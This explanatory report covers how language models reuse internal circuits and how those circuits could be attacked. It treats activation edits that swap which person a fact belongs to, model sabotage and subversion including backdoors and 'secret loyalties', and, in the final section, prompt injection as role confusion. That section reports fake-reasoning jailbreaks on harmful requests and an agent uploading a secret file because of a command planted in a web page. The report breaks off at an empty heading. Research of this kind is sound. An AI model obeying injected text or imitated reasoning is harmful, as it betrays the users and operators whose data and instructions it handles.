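# Attacks on internal mechanisms that language models reuse across tasks

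## How a language model reuses its parts, and what an attacker would need

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of writing and then use it for many tasks, so the same model may summarise contracts for a law firm, answer a shop's customers and write code for a bank. Researchers who study the inside of these models have found that some internal parts contribute to many of these tasks. The security question is whether someone who altered one such part in a deployed model could cause every application that runs on it to make the same kind of mistake. The most important mistake here is misattribution, which means assigning a fact, a belief, a statement or an instruction to the wrong person or source.

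### From text to output

Nearly all language models today are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A typical model has a few dozen layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is and brings over a mixture of the information stored there. The MLP block then processes each token separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

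If $x$ stands for one token's list of numbers, a layer does roughly this (real models also rescale $x$ along the way):

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

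Because each part only adds to the stream, its output stays available to every later part. Models also have relatively few large parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The models they studied have about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

A language model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it computes, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Changing a weight affects every later run until somebody restores the original value, but changing an activation normally affects only the current run, so an attacker has to repeat the change each time. Researchers also change activations to learn what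 effects those activations have, and call this an intervention.

Researchers have used interventions to show how models produce some simple behaviours. For example, if Matthew and Robert have fun at school and Robert then gives a ring to someone, a good continuation is "Matthew". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces how GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, produces this answer. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Others, called inhibition heads, add a signal about the repeated name to the residual stream. That signal steers a third group, the mover heads, away from "Robert", and they copy the remaining name into the output. A set of parts that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit.

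### Why the same parts serve several tasks

Merullo and colleagues then gave the model a task that looks unrelated. The text lists three objects with their colours, and the model must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads in the circuit for names, 25 (78%), including most of the mover heads, also belonged to the circuit for colours. This overlap was not guaranteed, since an earlier study of how GPT-2 Small compares numbers had found a circuit that had essentially no overlap with the one for names.

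The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and its inhibition heads were sending an unclear signal. When the researchers forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours, so that the model would suppress those colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to each question to set the heads, and an attacker who makes one fixed change to a model can't rely on that knowledge.

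Training may produce reusable parts because they improve predictions on many kinds of text. After each batch of text, training adjusts all the model's weights slightly in whatever direction improves its predictions. A head that copies the right word from earlier in a text helps with contracts, recipes and dialogue, so adjustments from all of them strengthen it. A separate copying head for each kind of text would have less data to learn from and would take up limited capacity. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable operations such as retrieval and binding (keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity) because they carry over to new contexts. They also offer two other explanations for shared parts. MLP blocks may do general work that every task needs, such as storing knowledge. A network also represents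 more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features end up in the same part. In that case, two tasks use the same part without sharing any computation, and changing the part need not cause the same error in both.

In their own experiment, whole attention heads and MLP blocks were widely shared across tasks, but single neurons mostly were not. They used five models and six tasks, from addition to school science questions. For each task, they found the circuit, meaning the parts that recurred across examples, and set the outputs of those parts to zero. When the parts were whole heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A second method of finding circuits put the difference at 5.4 points. With single neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

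Other recent evidence on reuse is just as mixed. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of a task's key heads stay the same across two styles of prompt, while unrelated tasks often use different heads. *Weight Patching* (2026) found only limited overlap among the top-ranked heads and neurons across six instruction-following tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also reports that searches on different tasks pick out different heads, but it finds a recurring common component whose effect transfers between tasks.

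Even a head that two tasks share may behave differently in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about a small graph: whether it has an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. When they changed only the question, the same heads influenced later parts of the model differently. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they then kept the question the same and added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in an early layer. The models switched from reading the fact they had been asked about to reading another one.

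This is a small, clear example of the error an attacker would want, a well-formed answer drawn from the wrong fact. Unlike the repair of the colour circuit, the edit did not require knowing the answer, because the same list of numbers was used for every graph. The experiment is still far from an attack on a model reading a contract, since the questions were true-or-false, there were only three facts to choose from, and the experimenters could change activations at will. The task also shaped a head's influence more strongly in Gemma than in Qwen. Compared with averaging over the two conditions, knowing whether the edit was in place reduced the error in predicting a later head's response by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

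### Five claims

For an attack on a shared mechanism to work as feared, five things have to be true together:

1. The mechanism is shared: several tasks depend on the same internal part or computation.
2. Someone can locate it.
3. The attacker has write access, meaning the ability to change weights or activations and not merely to read them.
4. The change gives coherent, systematic errors and not gibberish.
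5. The change goes unnoticed.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. Locating a mechanism, for instance, is harder than the Matthew and Robert example suggests. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same task, then measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks. The circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The circuit found for a task therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

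Damage to a model can also affect many tasks without making it fail in a coherent way. When the same researchers knocked out the parts that two tasks had in common, accuracy fell on all the tasks, and on every task except addition it fell further than when they knocked out the parts specific to one task. This shows that the model needs the shared parts, but not that anyone could make them fail in a chosen way. Users would also soon stop trusting an assistant that got worse at everything.

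### Who can reach what

Most people who deal with a language model can't touch its internals at all. The usual arrangement is as follows.

| Access | What it allows | Who ordinarily has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Sending text and seeing the reply | Users; businesses that build on a hosted model; most outside evaluators |
| Reading activations | Watching the model's internal numbers during a run | The developer's research staff; some evaluators; anyone who runs an open-weight model |
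| Changing activations | Altering those numbers during a run | Staff who control the software that runs the model, at the developer or a hosting provider; anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Reading weights | Inspecting or copying the model itself | Authorised staff at the developer; providers that host open-weight models; anyone who downloads one |
| Changing weights | Altering how the model computes from then on | Staff who train or deploy the model; providers that host open-weight models; anyone with an open-weight model, in their own copy |

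The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights. A closed-weight model is available only through the developer's interface or a similar one. The table's categories are slightly less clear-cut when a cloud company hosts a closed model, because its technicians may have physical access to the machines that run the model but no permission to read its weights.

The terms that writers on AI oversight usually use, black-box, grey-box and white-box access, are a poor guide to who could tamper with a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes watching activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. But its grey-box level also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on data the user chooses. Someone who fine-tunes a model through a hosted service changes its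 weights without seeing them, though the result is normally a separate version for that customer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently. Its typical grey-box party is a business that deploys another company's model and holds its logs and standing instructions, but none of its internals.

Someone can have write access to a model's activations, at least for their own requests, without having its weights, because some companies have sold control over activations as a product. According to Contrary Research, an investment research outlet, the interpretability company Goodfire launched a hosted service called Ember in December 2024 that let customers directly adjust a model's internal features.

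*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which evaluators work with prompts alone, as typical of most third-party evaluations. That has begun to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". None of this amounts to control over the production system. A company can let evaluators study a model closely without letting them alter the copy that serves the public, and Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can use some white-box tools through an interface while the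 weights stay on the developer's servers.

Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can modify them. OpenAI accepts in *gpt oss*, the safety documentation for its open-weight models, that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to bypass its refusals, and that it could not then revoke their access. But editing a downloaded copy changes only that copy, so to harm anybody else, the attacker has to get other people to run it.

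### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Security engineers divide the protection of a computer system into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. Confidentiality means keeping the weights, training data and users' text secret, so theft of the weights would breach it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the machinery that trains and runs the model. Availability means that the system is running when people need it. Breaches of confidentiality and integrity are separate harms, although an attacker who can copy a file can often alter it too. An attacker can copy the weights without changing the model that people use, or corrupt one weight without learning the values of the others.

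Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of attack on integrity. Model sabotage degrades a model, for example by making it less intelligent or less efficient. Model subversion embeds malicious behaviour, so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. Subversion ranges from a consistent political slant, to backdoors that stay inactive until a trigger appears in the text, to "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme for the attacker without any trigger. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because ordinary performance tests reveal it. They also consider a consistent political slant easy to detect, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. Backdoors are harder to detect because they can stay inactive during a test.

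Systematic misattribution falls between sabotage and subversion. Suppose an assistant swaps the two parties in every contract it summarises. If a lease obliges the landlord to repair the roof, the summary assigns the repair to the tenant. The summary is fluent and correctly includes the repair, and its only error is who must do it. This is sabotage in that it makes the model less accurate. It begins to look like subversion if the attacker is a landlord who profits from the confusion, although the model has acquired no aim and no trigger.

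Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights below poisoned training data as a threat because crude changes are easy to detect. Weights set to zero are plain to see, and random noise makes the model's predictions measurably worse than those of saved earlier versions. A precise change might show neither sign. The swap itself would still be easy to notice because, like a political slant, it would appear every time. A lawyer who checked a single summary against its lease would find it. An error confined to rare conditions could go unnoticed much longer, but it would no longer affect every application built on the model.

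## The mechanism that ties names to facts in a text

To summarise a lease correctly, a model has to match each duty to the right party. Models need this binding for nearly every kind of text, from medical notes to e-mail threads, so a single mechanism that handled all of it would be an obvious target for attack.

A model can store general knowledge in its weights, but it holds bindings in its activations, which last only for the run. The weights can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France because that fact appears often in training. They can't store who pays for the roof under a lease signed last week, so the model has to work that out from the text. The weights supply only the method for doing so, and an attacker who wanted the same error in every application would have to corrupt that method.

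### Labels for names and facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied very short texts, such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". They proposed that the model attaches an abstract label, called a binding ID, to each name and each country. Under this proposal, Alice and France share one label, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's label.

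In LLaMA 30B, a Meta model and the main one they tested, the labels turned out to be lists of numbers that the model simply adds to its other activations. Let $e$ be a name (an entity), $a$ a fact about it (an attribute), and $k$ the number of the pair, counting from 0. Then the activations at the name and at the fact are roughly

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

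where $f$ represents the word itself and $b$ is the label. Because the word and the label are separate terms, one can change while the other stays the same.

Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe the labels directly, so they estimated the difference between two of them, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, by averaging over 500 sampled texts. They added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should swap the two labels and leave the countries unchanged. Before the swap, the model correctly answered 99% of questions about the first person and 100% of those about the second. Afterward, its accuracy was 0% and 3%. Swapping the labels on the names had a similar effect (0% and 1%). When they swapped both sets of labels, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%, because each name matched its own country again. Adding random lists of numbers of the same size had almost no effect.

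Accuracy near zero means that the model reliably gave the other person's city, the kind of coherent error that the feared attack requires. A model that had only lost the link between people and cities would have had to guess between the two cities and been right about half the time. In a separate test on LLaMA 13B, making the two labels nearly identical did produce guessing, with accuracy close to 50%.

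The model also used the false links in further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA 65B, the text placed Elizabeth in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. The question gave the favourite colour of the person living in Paris, of the person living in Edinburgh and of two others, and asked which colour Elizabeth liked. To answer, the model had to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris and Paris to a colour. Swapping the labels cut accuracy from 73% and 79% to between 24% and 28%, so the wrong country usually led to the wrong colour.

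Three years later, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked why models learn such labels. They trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". They averaged the activations at the final name over many prompts about the first pair and did the same for the second pair. Then they swapped one average for the other in new prompts. They computed the averages on half of the names and tested the swap on the other half. With varied training data, the model gave the other person's attribute every time, so the labels did not depend on which names the text used.

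They did depend on the training data. When each word in training served only as a name or only as an attribute, the flip rate fell to 44%, and with a vocabulary of only five words it was 23%. A plain network without attention heads still reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied data drives models to learn the mechanism, whatever their architecture. If the same is true of large models, a developer could not avoid binding labels by choosing another architecture. But Li and Webb caution that it is unclear how large models learn the mechanism, since they train for much longer on mixed data and then go through further training stages.

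### How the model finds the answer

A label is useful only if the model can use it to look something up. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this lookup from the beginning of a text to the answer. They wrote simple stories with two characters, two objects and two states. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one character believes a container holds, and told it to answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing.

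They studied Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, all of which answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Most of the smaller models they tried did poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, got 72% right when the characters could not see each other and 31% when the story said who could see whom. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

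In these stories, the labels record order. The model labels Bob as the first character and Carla as the second, regardless of their names, and it labels the objects and the drinks the same way. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs. The model uses them in an operation they call a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of the ticket to the coat and gives the other half to the owner, who later presents it to get the coat back.

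The half on the coat corresponds to the *address*, a copy of the ordering ID that the model stores at an earlier token. The coat is the *payload*, the information stored beside the address. The owner's half is the *pointer*, a second copy of the ID at a later token. An attention head at the later token computes a list of numbers $q$ from the pointer and a list $k_s$ from each earlier token $s$. It then weights each earlier token in proportion to

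$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. When a pointer and an address match, $q \cdot k_s$ is large, so the head attends to that token and brings back its payload.

The model needs two lookbacks in a row to say what Carla believes the cup contains. For the first, the binding lookback, the model has stored the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as an address at the word "coffee", with "second drink" as the payload. At the end of the question, it holds the same IDs as a pointer. The pointer matches the address, so the model retrieves "second drink". In the second, the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer and matches an address at the word "coffee" whose payload is the word itself.

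If this account is right, the last token of the prompt should at some stage carry "second drink" but not yet "coffee". Prakash and colleagues looked for this stage with interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs the model on two texts and copies some activations from one run into the other. Their second story reversed the order and changed the drinks, so that the cup came first and held tea. The correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. They copied the activations at the last token, the colon after "Answer", from the tea story into the coffee story.

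In Llama-3-70B, copying them anywhere between layers 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer". Copying them after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases, because that word had already arrived by then.

"Beer" is not the correct answer for either story. The copied activations carried the pointer "first drink", and the model used it to look up the first drink in the story it was processing. If they had carried the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if they had carried nothing relevant, it would still have answered "coffee". This is strong evidence for the two-step account. It is also a small example of misattribution, because the model gives a well-formed answer that puts Bob's drink in Carla's cup.

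All these experiments measured interchange intervention accuracy, which tests an explanation of the model by the share of cases in which the altered model gives the answer that the explanation predicts. Here a high score also means that the model gave a wrong answer the researchers had chosen, but they could choose that answer only because they had written both stories.

The researchers found the other parts of the mechanism in earlier layers in the same way. Exchanging the stored addresses and payloads of the two drinks made the model name the other drink, most reliably between layers 33 and 38. Exchanging the ordering IDs at the characters and objects, between layers 20 and 34, had the same effect, but only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the exchange mostly failed to change the answer, because the pointer and the address both came from the altered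 IDs and still matched.

Feng and Steinhardt's double swap restored the correct answers for much the same reason. Damage that affects the labels on a name and its fact equally can cancel out, so corrupting the labels does not necessarily corrupt the answers.

### Who saw what

Some of the stories include a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his. Bob should then know what is in the cup. For these stories, Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third operation, the visibility lookback. The model forms a visibility ID at the added sentence, keeps one copy there as an address and sends another to the later tokens as a pointer. The payload seems to be the observed character's ordering ID, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because the stories had only two characters.

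To test this, they took a story in which one character could not see the other and copied in activations from a version in which that character could. If this worked, the model's answer would change from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying at the visibility sentence alone worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying at the question and answer alone worked after layer 31. Neither worked in the layers between, because the replaced half of the ticket no longer matched the other half. Copying in both places worked from layer 10 onwards.

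The altered model answers as if a character knew something the character doesn't know, which is a different error from naming the wrong drink. A similar error in a summary of a workplace dispute could make it appear that a manager knew about a fault when nobody had told them. The researchers didn't test texts of that kind. When they added just a third character, object and drink, none of the three models could consistently answer the questions that involved visibility, though all three could answer the simpler ones.

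### How much the tasks share

A model might use the same kind of labels for every task but store them differently in each. An attacker who learned to corrupt them in one task would then have to start again for the next. Feng and Steinhardt provide the most direct evidence on this. In texts with three people and three countries, they replaced the model's labels with ones computed from other tasks.

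| Where the labels came from | Accuracy on the questions about cities |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| The same facts, with all the names listed before the countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| No labels | 30% |
| Random numbers | 31% |

Chance accuracy was 33%. Labels from sentences about food worked nearly as well as the model's own, and even labels from coloured shapes recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that several tasks share a set of labels. Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and swapping them worked more reliably in larger models.

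They also found a task in which a model did not use binding labels. Tulu 13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had to remember which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative" before it classified a film review. It stored each letter together with its option, at the option's place in the text, instead of giving the two a common label. An attack on binding labels would presumably miss this task, even though multiple-choice questions are a very simple case of binding.

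Prakash and colleagues' results on a second dataset, BigToM, were less encouraging for an attacker than Feng and Steinhardt's table. BigToM is an existing set of more varied stories about true and false beliefs. In Llama-3-70B, copying activations between layers 33 and 51 changed an answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", much as it had changed "coffee" to "beer". The model seemed to use the same method in both datasets, but it kept the pointer in a different subspace, meaning that it used different directions in activation space to store the same kind of information.

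The researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary because its stories don't allow all the controlled changes that their own do. Still, a fixed change that disturbed the pointer in the restaurant stories might do little in BigToM. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Feng and Steinhardt moved labels at the names and facts, while the difference that Prakash and colleagues describe was at the last token. A model might store links the same way across tasks but look them up differently. The studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested that possibility.

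The evidence on attention heads is similarly mixed. Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium between the heads for their names task and those for their colours task, but that figure depends on their decision to count only the most important 2% of heads for each task. They also say they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

In the colours task, a few heads that were not among the main heads for the names task pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, the model lost track of which object it was about, and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, roughly what a model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 50%.

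In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen measured how far the influence of a set of heads extends beyond the task used to find it. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of Bs and Cs, measured how the number of each changed the model's preference between two answer words, then looked for the heads responsible. Setting the outputs of between 1 and 12 heads to zero removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols.

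The researchers then kept those heads fixed and tested 1,024 combinations, made up of 256 pairs of answer words in each of four orderings. The heads passed the test for strong reuse in only about 6% of the combinations. Passing required that removing the heads' outputs eliminate at least 85% of the effect, and that patching in their average outputs from the opposite count reproduce it with a score of at least 0.70. The heads could still have some influence in combinations where they failed the test.

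Some of the heads' influence carried over to ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports and answered whether more of them supported one state than another, for example that an item was open rather than closed. Removing eight heads that the researchers had chosen using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing heads chosen on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. The researchers could not tell whether the transferred heads helped the model weigh the reports or only helped it write "yes" or "no".

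The same caution applies to binding, although this experiment did not test it. Finding the heads behind one behaviour is weak evidence of which other behaviours depend on them, so anyone who claims that an attack would spread to other tasks has to test it on each one. Li and colleagues do note in their ethics statement that someone could use a located component to manipulate a model.

### Three routes to the same fact

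Even within a single task, models do not rely only on the ordering ID to reach the right answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used lists of up to twenty groups of linked items, compared with two to seven in the earlier studies they discuss. They ran two tasks on all nine models and ten tasks on two of them.

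The researchers told the mechanisms apart by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In one example, the first text has Ann loving ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. The model's new answer depends on what information those activations carry.

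| Mechanism | What the copied activations carry | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | A pointer to the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | A pointer to whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

All three mechanisms affected the answers. With twenty groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and most of the rest were items from groups near the position the pointer indicated. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive one when it asked for the first.

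Attention heads can't attend to later tokens, so when a model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it can't store anything about "tea" at "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs some other way to get from "tea" back to the name.

The researchers summarised the interaction in an equation. If $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, the score for the answer in group $i$ is

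$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the group that position points to, and its width $\sigma$ is larger for groups in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single group. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B's responses to interventions, then scored how closely the equation's predictions matched the model's behavior, with 1 meaning identical. The full equation scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50).

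These results are evidence against a single point of failure. Normally, all three mechanisms favor the same answer. If an attacker corrupted only the positional one, it would conflict with the other two, and the outcome would depend on the fact's place in the list and on what the question asked for. A summary of a contract might get the first and last parties wrong and most of the others right. This evidence is indirect, though, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues dropped terms from their equation and compared the scores. That shows how much each mechanism affects the answer, but not how accurately Gemma would answer if one of them stopped working.

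Short texts offer less protection. When a text has only two or three groups, as in the stories Prakash and colleagues used, position explains the model's answers well. A customer's two-line message or a contract between two parties is closer to those stories than to a list of twenty groups, so the redundancy may be weakest in some very common applications.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional information nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the very first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. They suggest this might help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The weakening could also make an attack harder to notice, because users who already see occasional mix-ups in long documents have less reason to suspect tampering.

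### From one prompt to every application

In experiments on several model families, researchers have changed a model's activations to make it fluently and predictably attribute a fact to the wrong person. But these changes affected only individual runs. None of the experiments altered a finished model's weights to disturb binding, so none shows a lasting attack.

The researchers also used information that would not be available for a fixed change to a model. Prakash and colleagues built a second story to match each original and knew exactly which token to overwrite. Feng and Steinhardt came closer to a general method, since a single average worked for every text in a task, but they still had to know where the first and second facts were, because they added numbers at one and subtracted them at the other. Li and Webb had to know which pair the question was about to decide which way to make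 the swap. In a real application, the number of people, the order of the facts and the wording of the question all change from one request to the next.

All of them had access to their models' internals, because they had trained the models themselves or used models whose weights were public. Prakash and colleagues altered activations in the 405-billion-parameter Llama without running it on their own machines, by using the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service that gives outsiders access to the internals of open-weight models. But they wrote the prompts themselves, whereas an attacker would need to interfere with other people's prompts without seeing them in advance.

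The experiments also ended after a short answer, usually a word or two. A deployed model may write several pages that mention the landlord and the tenant dozens of times each, and it looks up who is who repeatedly as it writes. The swap would have to hold every time to mislead a careful reader. If the tenant repairs the roof in one paragraph and the landlord repairs it in the next, the reader will probably notice and check the lease. None of these experiments tested whether a false link stays consistent over a text of that length.

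## Mistaking who is speaking: role confusion

In the binding experiments, researchers edited a model's activations to make it attribute one person's drink or city to another. Models also make mistakes about who wrote a passage, and an attacker can cause these mistakes just by putting text where the model will read it.

### Roles and their authority

A language model receives a whole conversation as a single stream of tokens. The software around the model inserts role tags into this stream to mark where each message begins and whose it is. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses five roles: system (the operator's standing instructions), user, the model's private reasoning, its replies, and tool (anything fetched from outside, such as a web page or an e-mail).

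The roles carry different amounts of authority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources of instructions as system, developer, user and tool, from most to least trusted. Developers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it exactly. Let $R$ be the set of replies that the more trusted roles still allow, and $S$ the set that the next role's own instructions allow. Once that role has had its turn, the allowed replies are

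$$R_{\text{new}} = R \cap S \ \text{ when } R \cap S \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = R \ \text{ when } R \cap S = \varnothing$$

The model should follow a less trusted instruction only when it can do so without breaking a more trusted one. The model's own reasoning isn't part of this ranking, but it still has authority because a model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without working them out again.

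In a prompt injection attack, text from a source with little authority gains the authority of a more trusted source. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists several cases in real products. In one, an attacker stole a company's internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot just by sending an e-mail, and the user didn't have to click on anything.

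### Measuring the role a model assigns

A model that obeys a stranger's e-mail may have misidentified it as the user's request, or it may have correctly identified it as outside text and obeyed it anyway. Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish these cases. A role probe is a simple classifier that predicts each token's role from the model's activations.

The obvious training material would be real conversations, but in those, user tags go with questions and reasoning tags go with analysis. A probe could get every answer right by detecting the writing style and ignoring the tags. Ye and colleagues instead took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text for each model, wrapped identical copies in each of the five tags, and trained the probe to tell which tag surrounded a token. The wording was the same in every copy, so the probe had to learn the effect of the tag itself. For a token $t$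 with activations $h_t$, it then gives a probability for each role, such as

$$\mathrm{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning.

The researchers first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. They then removed every tag, which should have left the probe with nothing to detect, but the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

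So a probe that had learned only how tags affect activations also responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. The 85% comes from one conversation, in a model whose roles are unusually easy to separate. But Ye and colleagues also sampled 200 real conversations and tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put tool tags around the users' messages, the probes still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

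Like style, a token's position can be a misleading cue. The probes' score for system text fell steadily as a token came later in the stream, and inserting real system tags made no difference. This may help explain why the later parts of long system instructions have less effect.

### From style to obedience

The researchers' main attack adds fake reasoning that imitates the target model's own to a user message or a web page. On 313 harmful requests, it succeeded about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models. Under standard attacks, these models had each complied with at most 4% of such requests.

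The researchers then had another model rewrite the invented reasoning, keeping the argument but removing features typical of the target model's style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The plausibility of the argument hardly mattered, since plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones 60%.

The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style causes obedience, because the researchers changed the style and kept the request and the argument. It is weaker evidence about how style does this, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once, and some of them could affect the model without changing the role it assigns. Ye and colleagues narrow the possibilities a little in an extended write-up of the paper, where they report that replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered success by 19%. The probe readings also fit their explanation. The invented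 reasoning scored 79% as reasoning, the model's real reasoning scored 68%, and the rewritten version scored 29%.

Their second experiment used the more familiar kind of injection, in which a web page contains a command that sounds like the user's. An agent (a model that can take actions, such as running programs) with access to a secret file had to summarise a page containing a command to upload that file. The researchers made 1,000 attempts, with 212 different wordings around the same command. They then sorted the attempts by how strongly the command registered as user text. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

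This is a correlation. The readings are taken before the model writes anything, so its answer can't have caused them, but a wording could raise the reading and separately make the model more compliant. Ye and colleagues partly address this by comparing wordings that all attributed the command to the user. Among these, a higher reading still went with more successful attacks. Showing that the internal signal itself matters would require changing it while leaving the text the same.

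### Changing the signal directly

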